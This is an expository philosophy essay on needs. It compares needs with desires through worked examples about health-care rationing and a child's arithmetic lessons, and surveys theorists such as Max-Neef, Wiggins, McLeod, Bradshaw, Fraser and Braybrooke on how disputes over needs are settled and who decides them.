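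A shy person may need help from somebody without needing it from anybody in particular. Her need for any one kind of help is then substitutable, in Wiggins's sense, though her need for help is not. Which kind she should get depends on what works, what it costs and what is available where she lives. Davies sees no reason why medicine should always be the last resort. Willpower, for example, will often work less well than painkillers, even though some doctors may want patients to try it first.

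### Needs and satisfiers

People who seem to disagree about needs may differ only about the means to the same end. The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef built a theory of development on this idea. In *Human Scale Development*, which he and two colleagues first published in Spanish in 1986, he lists nine fundamental needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. He believed that these are the same in every culture and period, and that only the *satisfiers*, the ways of meeting them, change. In the four-place form, his needs take the place of Y and his satisfiers the place of X. Food, for instance, is a satisfier of the need for subsistence rather than a need itself.

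Satisfiers don't have to be goods. Savings, a health service and a family can all provide protection. One satisfier may also serve several needs, as when villagers who run their own workshop earn a living, learn, create things and take part in decisions.

Max-Neef thought other satisfiers do harm. Status symbols are *pseudo-satisfiers*, which seem to meet a need for a while but make it harder to meet later. Paternalism is an *inhibiting* satisfier, because it protects people so much that they lack freedom and understanding. He called censorship and arms races *violators*. Governments adopt them to protect people, but in the long run they make people less safe. Someone who accepts the standard can still make this last criticism. A government may be wrong to say that it needs censorship to protect its citizens, even if they badly need protecting.

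Distinguishing needs from satisfiers can resolve some disagreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which members of a Bedouin tribe say they need camels, pita bread, good copies of the Koran and swords, while young New Yorkers say they need good Internet access and reliable mass transit. Camels and subway trains both get people where they want to go. A Bedouin might gladly exchange his camel for a pick-up truck, and a New Yorker who moved to the desert would soon stop asking for a subway.

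But the Bedouin would not exchange his Koran for a novel, even if he believed the novel would do just as much for his understanding and sense of identity. He doesn't regard the Koran as one of several ways to an end he shares with the New Yorkers. We could say that both groups need "understanding", but they would still disagree about what is worth understanding. To find out whether people differ only over satisfiers, we can ask whether they would accept a substitute that served the supposed common end equally well.

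People may also agree on all nine of Max-Neef's needs and disagree about which should take priority when they conflict. Max-Neef put staying alive first but did not rank the others. If a daughter wants to travel alone and her father forbids it, both may still accept that she needs protection and freedom. They could learn from crime figures how dangerous the journey is, but they would still have to judge how much danger is acceptable for the sake of her freedom.

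### The London motorways

Wiggins used a similar distinction against the planners who wanted to build motorways around London. People had argued that the roads were necessary to reach supermarkets and similar places. Brandon reports that Wiggins replied that the lasting need was for access to the facilities people often use, rather than for "mobility". A planner who thinks of the need as mobility will look for ways to move people, although moving the facilities can also give people access.

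The table shows how the case for a motorway changes with the description of Y. The top row gives the goal that Brandon thinks the planners had in mind.

| The standard, Y | Means that might serve it | When Londoners would need a motorway |
|---|---|---|
| life going on much as before, with more and more driving | new roads | probably, if traffic keeps growing |
| mobility | new roads, railways, buses | if public transport could not carry enough people |
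| access to shops, clinics and jobs | all of these, and also nearer facilities and home deliveries | if the facilities could not come closer either |

People want to drive partly to get about, and they want to get about partly to reach shops and clinics. Each end in the table is partly a means to the one below it, and the further down we go, the more alternatives there are to a motorway. But we can ignore the higher ends only if people have no other reason to care about them. If the council opens a clinic near a woman's home, she still has to cross London to see her sister. Some people also simply enjoy driving.

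Brandon welcomes the search for alternatives, and mentions that nobody has to travel to Amazon to get its goods. He thinks we can search for them by stating the means and ends more carefully, without Wiggins's absolute sense of "need". He also doubts that Wiggins has answered the planners, since their claim may well have been true if their end was the one in the top row.

We could test this by asking the planners whether they would give up the roads if shops and clinics were closer to people's homes. If they would, Wiggins has shown them a better means to their own end. If they wouldn't, he has proposed a different end, and they will want to know why they should prefer it to their own. He may have a good answer, given how many homes and communities the roads would have destroyed, but it would be a reason to choose a different Y.

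The planners might not have known what to say. Brandon admits that people can often state the X they want much more easily than the Y they want it for, and that the full Y may be almost impossible to describe. But asking about substitutes would still be useful, because planners who can't define the good life can often say whether a bus service would satisfy them.

### Three measures of health need

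Health care ought to be an easier case. Few people doubt that health is worth having, and researchers know a great deal about what treatments do. But a health service that promises to distribute care according to need has to decide whose need is greatest. Wagstaff and van Doorslaer (1998), in *Equity in Health Care Finance and Delivery*, discuss three ways of measuring it:

- *Severity.* The worse a patient's health is, the greater her need.
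- *Capacity to benefit.* The more that treatment could improve her health, the greater her need.
- *Resources required.* The more it would cost to exhaust her capacity to benefit, by treating her until further care would do no good, the greater her need. Culyer and Wagstaff proposed this definition in 1993.

Suppose A needs X for Y. The severity of the need is how far A is from Y. A's capacity to benefit is how much closer X can bring A to Y, and the resources required are the amount of X this takes.

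The three definitions can rank the same patients differently. Suppose we rate two patients' health from 0 to 100. Ruth has severe lung disease and a rating of 20, which a £40,000 operation would raise to 30. Peter has an arthritic hip and a rating of 60, which a £10,000 hip replacement would raise to 95. No further treatment would help either of them.

| Measure of need | Ruth | Peter | Greater need |
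|---|---|---|---|
| severity (100 minus present health) | 80 | 40 | Ruth |
| capacity to benefit | 10 | 35 | Peter |
| resources required | £40,000 | £10,000 | Ruth |
| resources required if keyhole surgery makes Ruth's operation cheaper | £8,000 | £10,000 | Peter |

Ruth is just as ill after the invention of keyhole surgery as she was before it, and has just as much to gain from an operation. But she now needs less health care than Peter if we measure need by the resources required.

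Wagstaff and van Doorslaer think severity is too simple a measure of need. A sick person needs medical care only if some available care can improve her health, and a healthy child may need a vaccine. Severity measures the need for health, which HealthKnowledge's *Concepts of Need and Social Justice*, a guide for public health students, similarly distinguishes from the need for health care. In the guide, the need for health includes problems that nobody knows how to treat.

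Capacity to benefit, which the guide describes as a common definition of need in Britain's National Health Service, takes account of whether treatment works. Wagstaff and van Doorslaer object that it measures need in units of health, although what people need is health care, so keyhole surgery makes no difference to the measured need. The definition also ignores how ill people are to begin with, so Ruth and Peter would have equal needs if each could gain 10 points. According to *Indeterminacy and the principle of need*, a principle of need should be able to count the more severely ill person as having the greater need.

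The resources required show a hospital how much care each patient could use, but they are a poor guide to priorities. Carter, Gordon and Watt (2016), in *Competing principles for allocating health care resources*, imagine two people, A and B, who must share six identical treatments. Both start with a health score of zero. A gains 33 points from her first treatment and reaches her maximum of 65 after five. B would reach 23 after six and, in the example, would need twelve to reach his maximum of about 24.

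If we share the treatments in proportion to the resources required, A gets about 1.8 and B about 4.2. Half of the treatments B requires would together add about one point to his health. Culyer, who supports this definition of need, does not recommend using it to share out care. Carter and colleagues show that A would get between three and four treatments if the aim were to maximise total health, and about 0.7 if it were to make the two people equally healthy.

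It seems sensible to combine severity with capacity to benefit, since both matter. *Indeterminacy and the principle of need* suggests a principle of this form:

> need = f(health shortfall, capacity to benefit)

But we then have to choose the function f. If we multiply the two numbers, Ruth scores 80 × 10 = 800 and Peter scores 40 × 35 = 1,400, so Peter has the greater need. If we think severity deserves more weight and square the shortfall first, Ruth scores 6,400 × 10 = 64,000 and Peter scores 1,600 × 35 = 56,000, so Ruth has the greater need. We can't decide whether to square the shortfall by learning more medical facts about either patient.

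Severity itself can be ambiguous. *Adaptation and illness severity* explains that Norway measures it by the number of good years of life a patient loses compared with a reference life. Suppose Ruth is 78 and could have expected ten more years in full health, but will live for four years at a rating of 20 out of 100. Those four years are worth 0.8 good years, so she loses 9.2. Peter is 40 and will live for another forty years at a rating of 60 unless he gets a new hip. Those years are worth 24 good years instead of 40, so he loses 16. By this measure Peter's condition is more severe, although Ruth's current health is much worse.

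### What experts can find out

Doctors and economists can settle much of this. They can discover whether Ruth's operation works, how many patients die of it, and whether a cheaper treatment would do as well. Their findings can refute a claim of need, however much everyone values health.

They can also show that an effective treatment uses money that would do more good elsewhere. In 2015, Tanzania's official list of "essential medicines" contained more than 500 items. Culyer (2015), in *Efficiency, Equity and Equality in Health and Health Care*, complains that the list included a cancer drug that the body assessing treatments for England and Wales did not consider cost-effective. In sub-Saharan Africa, vaccinating children against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, could save a year of healthy life for about $43. For a country with a small health budget that wants its people to be as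 healthy as possible, this is good evidence that the vaccine is more essential than the drug.

The same kind of evidence cannot settle whether to treat Ruth or Peter first. Before keyhole surgery, £40,000 would pay either for Ruth's operation or for four new hips. The operation would gain 10 points for one very sick woman, while the hips would gain 140 points in total for four people who were much better off to begin with. Surgeons and accountants can supply these figures, but someone still has to decide how much more a point matters to a person in Ruth's condition. Norway's rules for long-term care allow for this kind of judgement. According to *Needs assessment in long-term care*, the severity of a person's condition, the expected benefit and the resources required have to be weighed against one another.

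We can't avoid the choice by treating everyone, either. If Ruth and Peter both got all the care that could help them, Peter would be at 95 and Ruth at 30, and the gap between them would grow from 40 points to 65. A health service that aims to make people more equal therefore has to pursue something other than meeting needs as the three definitions measure them.

The ratings depend on value judgements, because somebody had to decide how many points to take off for pain and how many for being unable to climb stairs. People may also agree on "health" as the standard without agreeing on what it includes. Wagstaff and van Doorslaer mention that fertility treatment may do little for a person's health in a narrow sense but a great deal for her ability to flourish. How much she needs it depends on which of these the health service is meant to promote.

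In some parts of Britain, doctors can prescribe help with heating bills to patients who have certain lung conditions. A chest physician may be able to say whether a warmer flat would do Ruth as much good as an operation. But the physician can't tell from medical training whether the money should come from the health budget, and Davies thinks no definition of medical need will settle this either, because it is mainly a political question.

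## Are disagreements about needs harder to settle than disagreements about desires?

Anyone can find out whether Ruth wants a warmer flat by asking her, but it is hard to say whether the health budget should pay for her heating. Cases like this suggest that disagreements about needs are harder to settle than disagreements about desires, because only claims of need rely on a standard. We can test this idea by looking for the evidence that would settle a single dispute.

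Ella is nine. Her mother says she needs extra arithmetic lessons, and her teacher says she doesn't. In the four-place form, the mother's claim is that Ella, in her present circumstances, will not reach some standard without the lessons. The mother and the teacher could be disagreeing about any of the following.

| What may be at issue | How they might differ | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
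| Ella's condition | her mother thinks she can't do long division; her teacher thinks she was tired on the day of the test | a second test, her exercise books, an eye test |
| the effect of lessons | her teacher thinks she will pick it up by the summer anyway | the progress of similar children with and without lessons |
| the standard | her teacher is thinking of following the class, her mother of getting into a selective school | asking shows which standard each has in mind, but no test shows which they ought to use |
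| the threshold | both are thinking of following the class, but they disagree about how much of a lesson a child can afford to miss | a published pass mark, if there is one, and otherwise argument |

Suppose that Ella will score 52 out of 100 in the summer without lessons and 60 with them, and that nothing else would help. A child needs 50 to follow the class and 58 to pass a selective school's entrance examination. Ella then needs lessons for the examination but not for the class. If the school raised its pass mark to 65, lessons alone would not be enough. The answer to what she needs changes with the threshold, even though nobody has learned anything new about her.

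Even the factual questions are not always easy. On Colton's analysis, whether someone needs a thing depends on how their life would go with it and without it, and only one of these ever happens. Ella's teacher has to rely on what happened to other children. If a school gives lessons to half of its weaker pupils, chosen at random, it can find out how much the lessons help on average, but they may help Ella more or less than that.

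Now suppose her mother says that Ella *wants* extra lessons and her father denies it. He may think that Ella said so only to please her mother, or that she likes the idea but will hate losing her Saturdays. He can check without referring to any pass mark, by asking Ella when her mother is out of the room, offering her a choice between a lesson and football, and seeing whether she still goes after the first month.

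### Why desires look easier to settle

People are usually the best authority on what they want. If Ella sincerely says that she wants lessons, that is evidence that she does, and anyone who doubts it should have a reason. Her choices are further evidence.

McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, points out that we normally take people's word about their everyday needs too. If a man on a long walk says he needs a drink, his companions believe him, just as they would if he said he wanted one. But his doctor may know of a need he has never suspected, or even know that the man needs to avoid what he thinks he needs.

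McLeod argues that we know our own needs as we know other people's, by inference or because somebody tells us. Several philosophers have said that people can feel their needs as they feel some desires, but McLeod found no argument for this in their work and thinks it is false. Thirst is usually a good sign that someone needs to drink, but some medicines make people thirsty when they have had plenty of water, and someone with a stomach injury may need water and also need not to swallow any. If someone feels thirsty, it follows that they are thirsty, but not that they need a drink. McLeod recognises that the opposing view would be convenient, since patients who could feel their needs would have a good answer to overbearing doctors, but this is only a motive for believing it.

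So if Ella says that she needs help, we have good evidence that she finds arithmetic hard, but much weaker evidence about what would help her. McLeod makes the same point about a man with recurrent knee pain. He may know from the pain that he needs something, but not whether he needs surgery, exercises or a painkiller.

Ella can also end questions about whether she wants lessons without giving a reason, but she can't do this when the question is whether she needs them. If her father asks why she wants lessons and she says "I just do", she has given him no reason to doubt that she wants them. If she says "I just need them", he still doesn't know what she would fail to achieve without them. "I just want them" answers only whether she wants them, so her father may reasonably ask for more if he has to pay £40 an hour.

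### How the words affect the evidence

Ella's school runs a remedial arithmetic class that the pupils call Thursday Club. Ella knows only that her best friend goes and that there are biscuits. She tells her mother that she wants to go to Thursday Club but doesn't want remedial arithmetic. Both statements are true because what she wants depends on how she thinks of it, as with the sailor and his ascorbic acid. Philosophers therefore call "want" an intentional verb. Wiggins argued that "need" is not one, and McLeod finds his argument convincing. If Ella needs the remedial class, she needs Thursday Club, however she thinks of it.

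Someone collecting evidence of desires therefore has to be careful about how the desired thing is described. Ella's mother can't tell the school that her daughter wants remedial arithmetic just because Ella is keen on Thursday Club. Watching Ella set off every Thursday wouldn't settle the matter either, since she would go whether the arithmetic or the biscuits attracted her. The description matters less for evidence about needs. If an inspector studied the class under the name "Intervention Group B" and found that it helps children like Ella, his report is evidence that she needs Thursday Club.

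A name can still make a practical difference to a need. Ella might stop trying if she heard the word "remedial", and the class would then do her no good. But her teacher can investigate the word's effect on her like any other effect.

### Supplying a standard without noticing

In the 1970s the philosopher Robert Stalnaker described conversation as taking place against a *common ground*, which is what speakers take for granted and expect one another to take for granted. A sentence *presupposes* something if people would normally say the sentence only when that thing is already part of the common ground. If a woman tells her colleagues that she has to collect her sister from the station, those who didn't know she had a sister add the fact to what they take for granted, without comment. David Lewis called this *accommodation* in "Scorekeeping in a Language Game" (1979). He thought that it also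 happens with "can" and "must", because hearers tend to adopt whatever range of possibilities makes the speaker's remark acceptable.

"Ella needs extra lessons" presupposes a standard that she would fail to meet without them, and hearers who don't know of one will assume one. When a woman mentions her sister, colleagues who didn't know she had one all assume the same fact, that she has a sister. But two people who hear that Ella needs lessons may assume different standards without realising it.

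Brandon (1987), in *Ellipsis and Ideology*, gives the example "We need to encourage creativity". One hearer may think that television would be more interesting if people were more creative. Another may remember a relative's child who might have stayed at school if his teacher had let him draw abstract designs. Either thought can convince the hearer that he has understood something definite and agrees with it, even though neither establishes what the claim means or whether it is true. The speaker may have had nothing definite in mind either.

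Brandon also considers what people call "relevant" for a typical schoolboy. They will easily agree that plumbing is relevant and the piano is not, because they are thinking of the taps he will probably have to mend. Since nobody mentions this, nobody asks what he might be doing in thirty years or what else a school might hope to give him.

Agreement of this kind may last for months. Suppose that Ella's teacher gives way in the autumn and agrees that Ella needs lessons. By Easter, Ella can follow the class, so her teacher stops the lessons. Her mother is furious, because the entrance examination is in June. The teacher and the mother had supplied different standards from the beginning, but neither had reason to notice while the lessons continued.

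Hearers may also assume that a speaker's standard is kinder than it is. Like the evil king in Shaw's example, a speaker may rely on a standard unrelated to the good of the people she mentions. If a head teacher says that the weakest pupils need more arithmetic, parents will probably assume that she is thinking of the children's good. She may instead be thinking of the school's published results, and her sentence would be just as correct.

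People can also agree on a claim about desires while wanting different things. "Parents want better schools" is true of parents who want stricter discipline and of parents who want less of it. But we can discover this by asking the parents, since each can say what he or she wants. If we ask the people at a meeting what standard they had in mind when they agreed that children need more arithmetic, they may have had no single standard to report.

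### Do the mother and the teacher contradict each other?

Ella's mother says, "She needs lessons," and her teacher replies, "No, she doesn't." If one is thinking of the examination and the other of the class, then on the figures above both are right, and they don't contradict each other, just as Mary and John didn't over the dress. Yet the teacher seems to be rejecting what the mother said, and they may keep arguing even after each learns what the other meant.

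David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell offered an explanation of such exchanges in "Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms" (2013). Two people can use a word with different meanings, and each say something true, while disagreeing about how people ought to use it. When they pursue this disagreement only by using the word in their own ways, Plunkett and Sundell call the exchange a *metalinguistic negotiation*. One example is an argument about whether the racehorse Secretariat was a great athlete. Both sides may know all the facts about the horse and differ only over whether "athlete" should apply to animals, which matters to them because the word confers an honour. On this view, Ella's mother and teacher are each using "needs" to press for a standard.

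We can test the proposal by telling each woman what the other has in mind. If the teacher says, "Oh, for the examination? Then of course she does," they had only misunderstood each other. If she replies that getting into a selective school isn't something Ella *needs*, we can ask both of them to continue without the word. They will probably go on to argue about whether Ella should sit the examination, or whether a school should spend its teachers' time helping her leave for another. In that case they disagreed mainly about which aim to pursue for Ella, and "needs" was a way of claiming that one aim was important.

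The proposal fits better where something depends on the word itself. If the council pays for lessons only for children "in need", Ella's mother has a good reason to argue about what counts as need. Plunkett and Sundell can accommodate both cases, since they think that people usually argue over words because of what follows from using them. But if we describe the dispute as a negotiation over a word, we may overlook that one side can have much better reasons than the other. A teacher who knows that selective schools make anxious children miserable has a reason for her standard that has nothing to do with language.

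But sometimes the two women do contradict each other. Both may have the same standard in mind, such as avoiding harm to Ella, which Brandon takes to be the default when nobody mentions a purpose. We could ask the mother whether she would withdraw her claim if she learned that missing the selective school would not harm Ella. If she would, she and the teacher share a standard but disagree about what Ella must have to meet it, and at most one of them is right.

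Brandon thinks the teacher should answer as John should have answered Mary, by accepting the need but questioning the end it serves. The advice is sound, but he admits that people tend to ignore his calls to be more specific.

### Why desires can be hard to settle

Ella's desire for lessons is harder to establish if she wants to be good at arithmetic but also wants to keep her Saturdays free. She may then have no overall preference until she has to choose, and choosing may help to form her preference as well as reveal it. She may also be wrong about what she wants. She might think she wants the lessons, then find out when her father takes over the driving that she wanted the half-hour alone with her mother in the car.

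Choices are inconclusive evidence of desires, because people act on their beliefs as well as their desires. If Ella picks the Saturday class over football, she may want to learn arithmetic, or she may think, mistakenly, that her friend will be there. Anyone who infers desires from behaviour, or programs a machine to do so, has to make assumptions about beliefs. We also use "want" in more than one sense. We may tell a guest who is reaching for the sour milk, "You don't want that one", although in another sense she obviously does.

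Hunter, in *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, proposes more radically that to want a thing is to lack it and need it. What a thing needs depends, in his view, on what it takes to be a good thing of its kind. A thirsty geranium therefore wants water, and a rusty gear wants oil, in the same sense that people want things. Hunter expects the objection that we often know what we want without knowing what we need. He replies that we pay most attention to the wants people know they have, since people can act on those, and so we forget the others. If he is right, the contrast between needs and desires disappears, and nobody could settle whether Ella wants lessons without deciding what she needs them for and whether she ought to be aiming at it.

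English does have such a sense of "want", as when people say that a house wants repairing. But when Ella's father denies that she wants lessons, he means that she has no wish for them, and he could add without contradiction that they would make her better at arithmetic. Hunter has some sympathy with the view that "want" has several related senses and that he is describing only one of them. His more modest observations, that people's wants conflict and that people can be ignorant of them, are correct even if we reject his definition.

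Deprivation can also change what people want. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are not worth having. Sen argued that desires are a poor measure of how well people are doing, partly because those who have gone without for a long time may stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. Suppose Ella's parents pay for her brothers' lessons but have never offered her any, and she says she doesn't want them.

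A girl who says she doesn't want arithmetic lessons may be hiding a desire that she would admit to a sympathetic aunt. If she really has no such desire, it isn't hard to establish what she wants, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give it. Someone who thinks her upbringing has distorted her desires has to judge what she would want if her parents had treated her like her brothers, and nobody can observe that. He also has to say why going without arithmetic lessons is a deprivation. Many children don't want to play the harp because nobody ever offered them one, and few people would call them deprived. To explain the difference, he has to say what a child ought to be able to do, which is the kind of standard that theories of need try to supply. So critics of adapted desires can't avoid the dispute over standards by talking about desires instead of needs.

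### Establishing a need without asking

A need can be far easier to establish than a desire. When paramedics find a woman unconscious by the road and bleeding heavily, they can see at once that she needs someone to stop the bleeding if she is to live. To learn what she would want, they would have to find her family or something she had written, and then judge whether what they found applied to an accident like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case of an unconscious victim to argue for a separate point, that need can create an obligation between strangers.

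McLeod explains how people acquire such knowledge. Borrowing a distinction from medicine, he says that needs have *signs*, which other people can observe, and *symptoms*, which the person reports. An unconscious woman reports nothing, and neither does a baby or a rose, but observers can recognise their needs from signs if they know enough about beings of that kind. In the case of a rose, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

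1. Roses have wilted or died whenever people have seen them go without water.
2. So roses in general do not flourish without water.
3. The best explanation is that they *cannot* flourish without it, which is to say that they need it.
4. This rose is wilting and its soil is dry, so it needs water now.

The third step goes beyond what a gardener can see, because it concerns what is possible for roses, not just what has happened to them. McLeod still thinks it is reasonable, and compares it to concluding that salt is soluble after watching it dissolve. The last step can go wrong in particular cases, since roses also wilt when their roots are waterlogged. A careful gardener therefore feels the soil first, just as a careful doctor asks a thirsty patient what medicines he is taking. Ella's teacher reasons in the same way when she recognises, in a page of wrong answers, a mistake she has seen other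 children make.

When the standard for a need is numerical, we can calculate how much someone needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who needs 2,000 kilocalories a day for a healthy life but has food for only 1,500. We can work out that she needs another 500 without knowing how hungry she is.

But McLeod's account explains only part of what Ella's mother and teacher disagree about. He limits it to the needs people have as living things. A teacher can use reasoning like his to predict how lessons will affect Ella's score, but not to find out what score she ought to reach.

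### Comparing like with like

Suppose the school can pay for lessons for only one pupil, and Ella and her classmate Sam both want the place. Even if everybody agrees that they want it equally, the head teacher still has to choose. She could give the place to the child who is further behind, the one who would gain more, or the one who asked first, and she would have to defend her choice to the other child's parents. If Ella wanted the place more than Sam did, the head would still have to explain why wanting it more should decide the matter.

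Disagreements about needs seem harder to settle largely because people compare the mostly factual question of whether somebody has a desire with the evaluative question of which standard deserves support. Between the two factual questions of whether Ella wants lessons and whether she would fail the examination without them, the desire is usually easier to establish, because she can say what she wants and nobody has to predict her marks. Desires are often harder to establish than needs, however, when the person is a baby, is unconscious or has conflicting desires. There is also no general reason to expect the evaluative question of whose desires should count to be easier than the question of which standards should count.

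One lasting disadvantage of needs is that the evaluative question comes up sooner. Ella's parents can agree that she wants lessons and then argue about whether she should have them. Her mother and her teacher can't agree on whether "she needs lessons" is true until they have settled which standard they mean. Otherwise they may spend the whole meeting on her test results, each convinced that the other is ignoring the facts, although both would accept the same figures. They could avoid this if either mentioned the entrance examination.

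## Who decides what people need when they do not agree?

Once Ella's mother has mentioned the entrance examination, she and the teacher know what they disagree about, but somebody still has to decide whether the school will pay for the lessons. In *Needs as claims*, Spicker (1993) thinks this practical question is part of what it is to have a need. On his account, a person is in need if she has a problem that will harm her and lacks something that would remedy it. If a man with a learning disability runs his own home, holds a job and has friends, his impairment doesn't give him a need for any service. If he did need one, saying so would make a claim on whoever provides it.

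Someone who claims to need something asks other people to accept both that there is a problem and that somebody ought to respond to it. A housing officer may agree that a flat is damp but say that the repair is the tenant's own job. The claimant therefore depends on someone with the standing to accept or refuse her claim.

Spicker adds that people tend to recognise only the needs that some service already meets. In Britain in 1993, people who had trouble walking were considered to need adaptations to their homes, which were widely available, but people who had trouble breathing were not considered to need air conditioning. He thinks this was only because nobody provided it. He is probably right about what officials recognise, but whether a woman with bad lungs must have cool air to get through a hot summer does not depend on what her council supplies. If we treated the need and the claim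 as the same thing, the council could abolish her need by closing a service. Like Fletcher's dehydrated man, she can need something that nobody will bring her.

### Leaving it to experts

Schools mostly let trained adults decide what pupils need. Tyler's planner, for example, decides by measuring pupils against a norm. Noddings thinks that schools pay too much attention to needs inferred in this way and too little to the needs that pupils express.

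Suppose Daniel, who is fifteen, is well below the norm in algebra but spends his evenings repairing engines and asks his school for a workshop. His teacher knows things he doesn't, such as which courses will be closed to him at eighteen if he gives up algebra. That is a good reason to believe her about the consequences, but a weaker reason to let her decide how much those courses should matter to him, since a test can show how far he is from a norm but not whether he ought to reach it.

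Noddings doesn't think schools should grant every wish. She suggests treating a want as a need if it is lasting or intense, if it serves an end that is at least harmless and hard to reach otherwise, if the people asked can provide the thing, and if the person who wants it will do his share. Daniel's workshop might meet these conditions, but a classmate's sudden wish for a drum kit probably would not. Considering what people can provide helps more in deciding what to give Daniel than in finding out what he needs. An adult would still have to judge which ends are harmless.

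Experts sometimes overrule people altogether. Spicker mentions that the law makes children go to school and allows doctors to commit mentally ill people to hospital. We consider these people unable to choose responsibly, but authorities also add fluoride to the water of adults who can. An adult who accepts everything a dentist tells her about what fluoride does for teeth may still object to having no choice about what is in her water.

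The experts' norm may also reflect the interests of whoever pays them. In *The myth of meeting needs revisited*, Lawy and Armstrong return to Armstrong's 1982 claim that the needs adult education is supposed to meet are political constructions. They report that Britain's national institute for adult education regularly criticised Labour governments after 1997 for stressing the economic benefits of learning. Policy put the "learning needs" of the young first, because teaching older people did not look like the same kind of investment. Under that policy, a young welder who lacks a certificate counts as needing education more than a retired woman who can barely read.

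Lawy and Armstrong are right to ask where such norms come from, but it doesn't follow that governments create the needs. A minister can decide that literacy in old age is not worth paying for, but that decision doesn't determine whether an older woman can read a letter from her doctor.

### Four kinds of need

In 1972 Jonathan Bradshaw, a British scholar of social policy, published a classification that many planners still use. It sorts needs by how people establish them. We can use it to ask whether Joan, who is 81 and finds it hard to climb into her bath, needs the council to fit a walk-in shower.

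| Kind of need | How it is established | Does Joan need a shower? |
|---|---|---|
| normative | an expert applies a standard | no: the council's standard is that a person cannot use a bath even with a grab rail, and Joan just can |
| felt | people say what they think they need | yes: she dreads the bath and thinks she needs a shower |
| expressed | people ask for the service | no: she has not applied, because she thinks the showers are for people worse off than she is |
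| comparative | people resemble others who already have the service | yes: equally frail neighbours got showers before the council tightened its standard |

Lawy and Armstrong describe comparative need differently, as a person wanting something because she judges that others have it. That would make it a kind of felt need. Spicker instead groups it with normative need, since both rely on an outside judge. Spicker's grouping fits Bradshaw's idea better, because Joan would be in comparative need even if she had never seen her neighbours' bathrooms.

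The answers in each row can change while Joan's condition stays the same. If her daughter fills in the form, Joan has an expressed need. If the council had never fitted any showers, she would have no comparative need, though the bath would be just as hard to get into. What she says and does is evidence of her difficulty, the council's standard sets a threshold, and the comparison with her neighbours shows whether the council is treating people consistently. But the need itself depends on whether she can wash safely without a shower.

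Most British services wait for people to express their needs, which avoids forcing help on anyone. But Spicker points out that many people don't know what they could claim, are put off by the trouble of claiming, or are reluctant to ask. Bradshaw thought that nobody demands a service without feeling a need for it. Spicker doubts this, since parents may claim Child Benefit just because they are entitled to it.

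Giving priority to felt need is also difficult. Suppose two tenants live in equally bad flats, and one becomes depressed while the other copes. According to Spicker, hardly any housing scheme would move the depressed tenant first, because that would penalise the other for coping. Treating them alike seems fair if both are suffering equally and only one complains. But if the depressed tenant is suffering more, the scheme treats unequal needs as equal because damp is easier to measure than distress.

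Susan Clayton objected in 1983 that Bradshaw's scheme gives no way to weigh one kind of need against another. Spicker agrees, but thinks the difficulty largely disappears once we see the four kinds as competing claims on a service. The strength of each claim then matters, and it depends on things like political support, perceived legitimacy and how the service works. Councils defined housing need by overcrowding and missing amenities partly because these are easy to measure and apply consistently. Many day nurseries had vague admission rules because social workers wanted to keep their discretion.

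This explains a good deal about why Joan may or may not get her shower, but not whether she ought to. Spicker says that the moral strength of a claim depends mainly on social values, but a society may value frail old people very little. He suggests that hospitals may have given elderly patients a lower level of service partly because people thought these patients contributed less. If accepted values determined what people ought to receive, those patients would have had no grounds for complaint.

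### Fraser on the politics of interpretation

In "Talking about Needs" (1989), the American philosopher Nancy Fraser examined how some people's understanding of a need prevails over others'. She accepts that a claim of need has the form "A needs X in order to Y". Almost everyone will agree that homeless people need shelter to survive a cold winter, but people disagree about whether they need the police to let them sleep beside a warm air vent, a bed in a hostel, or a permanent home. If they need a home, there is a further question of whether they also need lower rents or better wages to keep it. Fraser thinks that theorists who ask only how to distribute the means of meeting needs take the answers to such questions for granted.

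She distinguishes three struggles over needs. The first is over whether a need is a public matter or one for families and markets. The second is over how to interpret the need, and so over what would satisfy it. The third is over whether anyone will provide what would satisfy it.

Her example of wife-beating shows why the second struggle matters. Feminists in the 1970s persuaded many people that it was a political problem and not a private quarrel, and they opened refuges where women who had been beaten helped one another. They thought these women needed housing, jobs and their own income so that they could leave for good. When local governments began to fund refuges, they brought in professional staff and new regulations. Many refuges then came to treat the women as clients who needed therapy, although the women's injuries had not changed and everybody still wanted them to be safe.

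Fraser thinks some interpretations of people's needs are better than others. She would judge them partly by how open and equal the discussion that produced them was, and partly by whether acting on them would put some groups at a disadvantage. These tests can conflict, since an open meeting may vote for a rule that leaves a minority worse off. They also have to be combined with ordinary research. For example, researchers would have to compare what happens to women who get counselling or a flat to find out which does more to keep them from returning to a violent husband. The women in a refuge will know a lot about this, which is a reason to include them in the discussion apart from equality.

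### Braybrooke's procedure

Fraser offers tests for a discussion but no method for ending one. Braybrooke goes further in *Meeting Needs*. He first separates the people whose needs are in question from the people who make the policy. They may be the same, as when a town votes on its own water supply, or quite different, as when a parliament decides what to provide for refugees. The procedure then runs roughly as follows:

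1. The policymakers agree on a list of matters of need, using his four social roles as a test of what belongs on it.
2. They set a minimum standard of provision for each item. It can differ from person to person.
3. They count how many people fall below each minimum, and how many would do so under each policy they are considering.
4. They give meeting the minimum standards precedence over satisfying mere preferences.

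Suppose that 60 households in a town fall below the minimum for housing. One plan would reduce this to 40 and another to 25. The second plan is better for housing, and we can tell this without measuring anyone's happiness. Anyone who disputes the result has to say whether she objects to the list of needs, the minimum or the count.

The policymakers may not have to agree completely. Two councillors who disagree about whether two rooms are enough for a family of five can both start with the families who have only one room. But once those families have been rehoused, the councillors will need to agree on a minimum, and Braybrooke's procedure assumes that policymakers already agree enough to set one. The procedure also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the list of needs, because anything left off it has to wait.

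### The charge of paternalism

Griffin's scholars want a library extension, but they would have to accept exercise equipment first, because everyone counts health as a need and few people count libraries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the worry is that an outside agency, to treat people equally, has to decide what each of them needs, and it may get this wrong or override what they themselves think important.

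The scholars' case supports this objection unusually well because they are adults, they know the facts about their health, and they will be the ones to suffer if they have chosen badly. Parents who spent the money for their daughter's medicine on books could not defend their choice in this way.

Even so, the scholars object only to putting their need for exercise before their library. An agency that sent them a rowing machine would be right about what they need, but that need doesn't settle what the agency should give them. So the paternalism in Griffin's example comes from the rule that needs take precedence, and a theorist could relax that rule and still hold that needs are objective.

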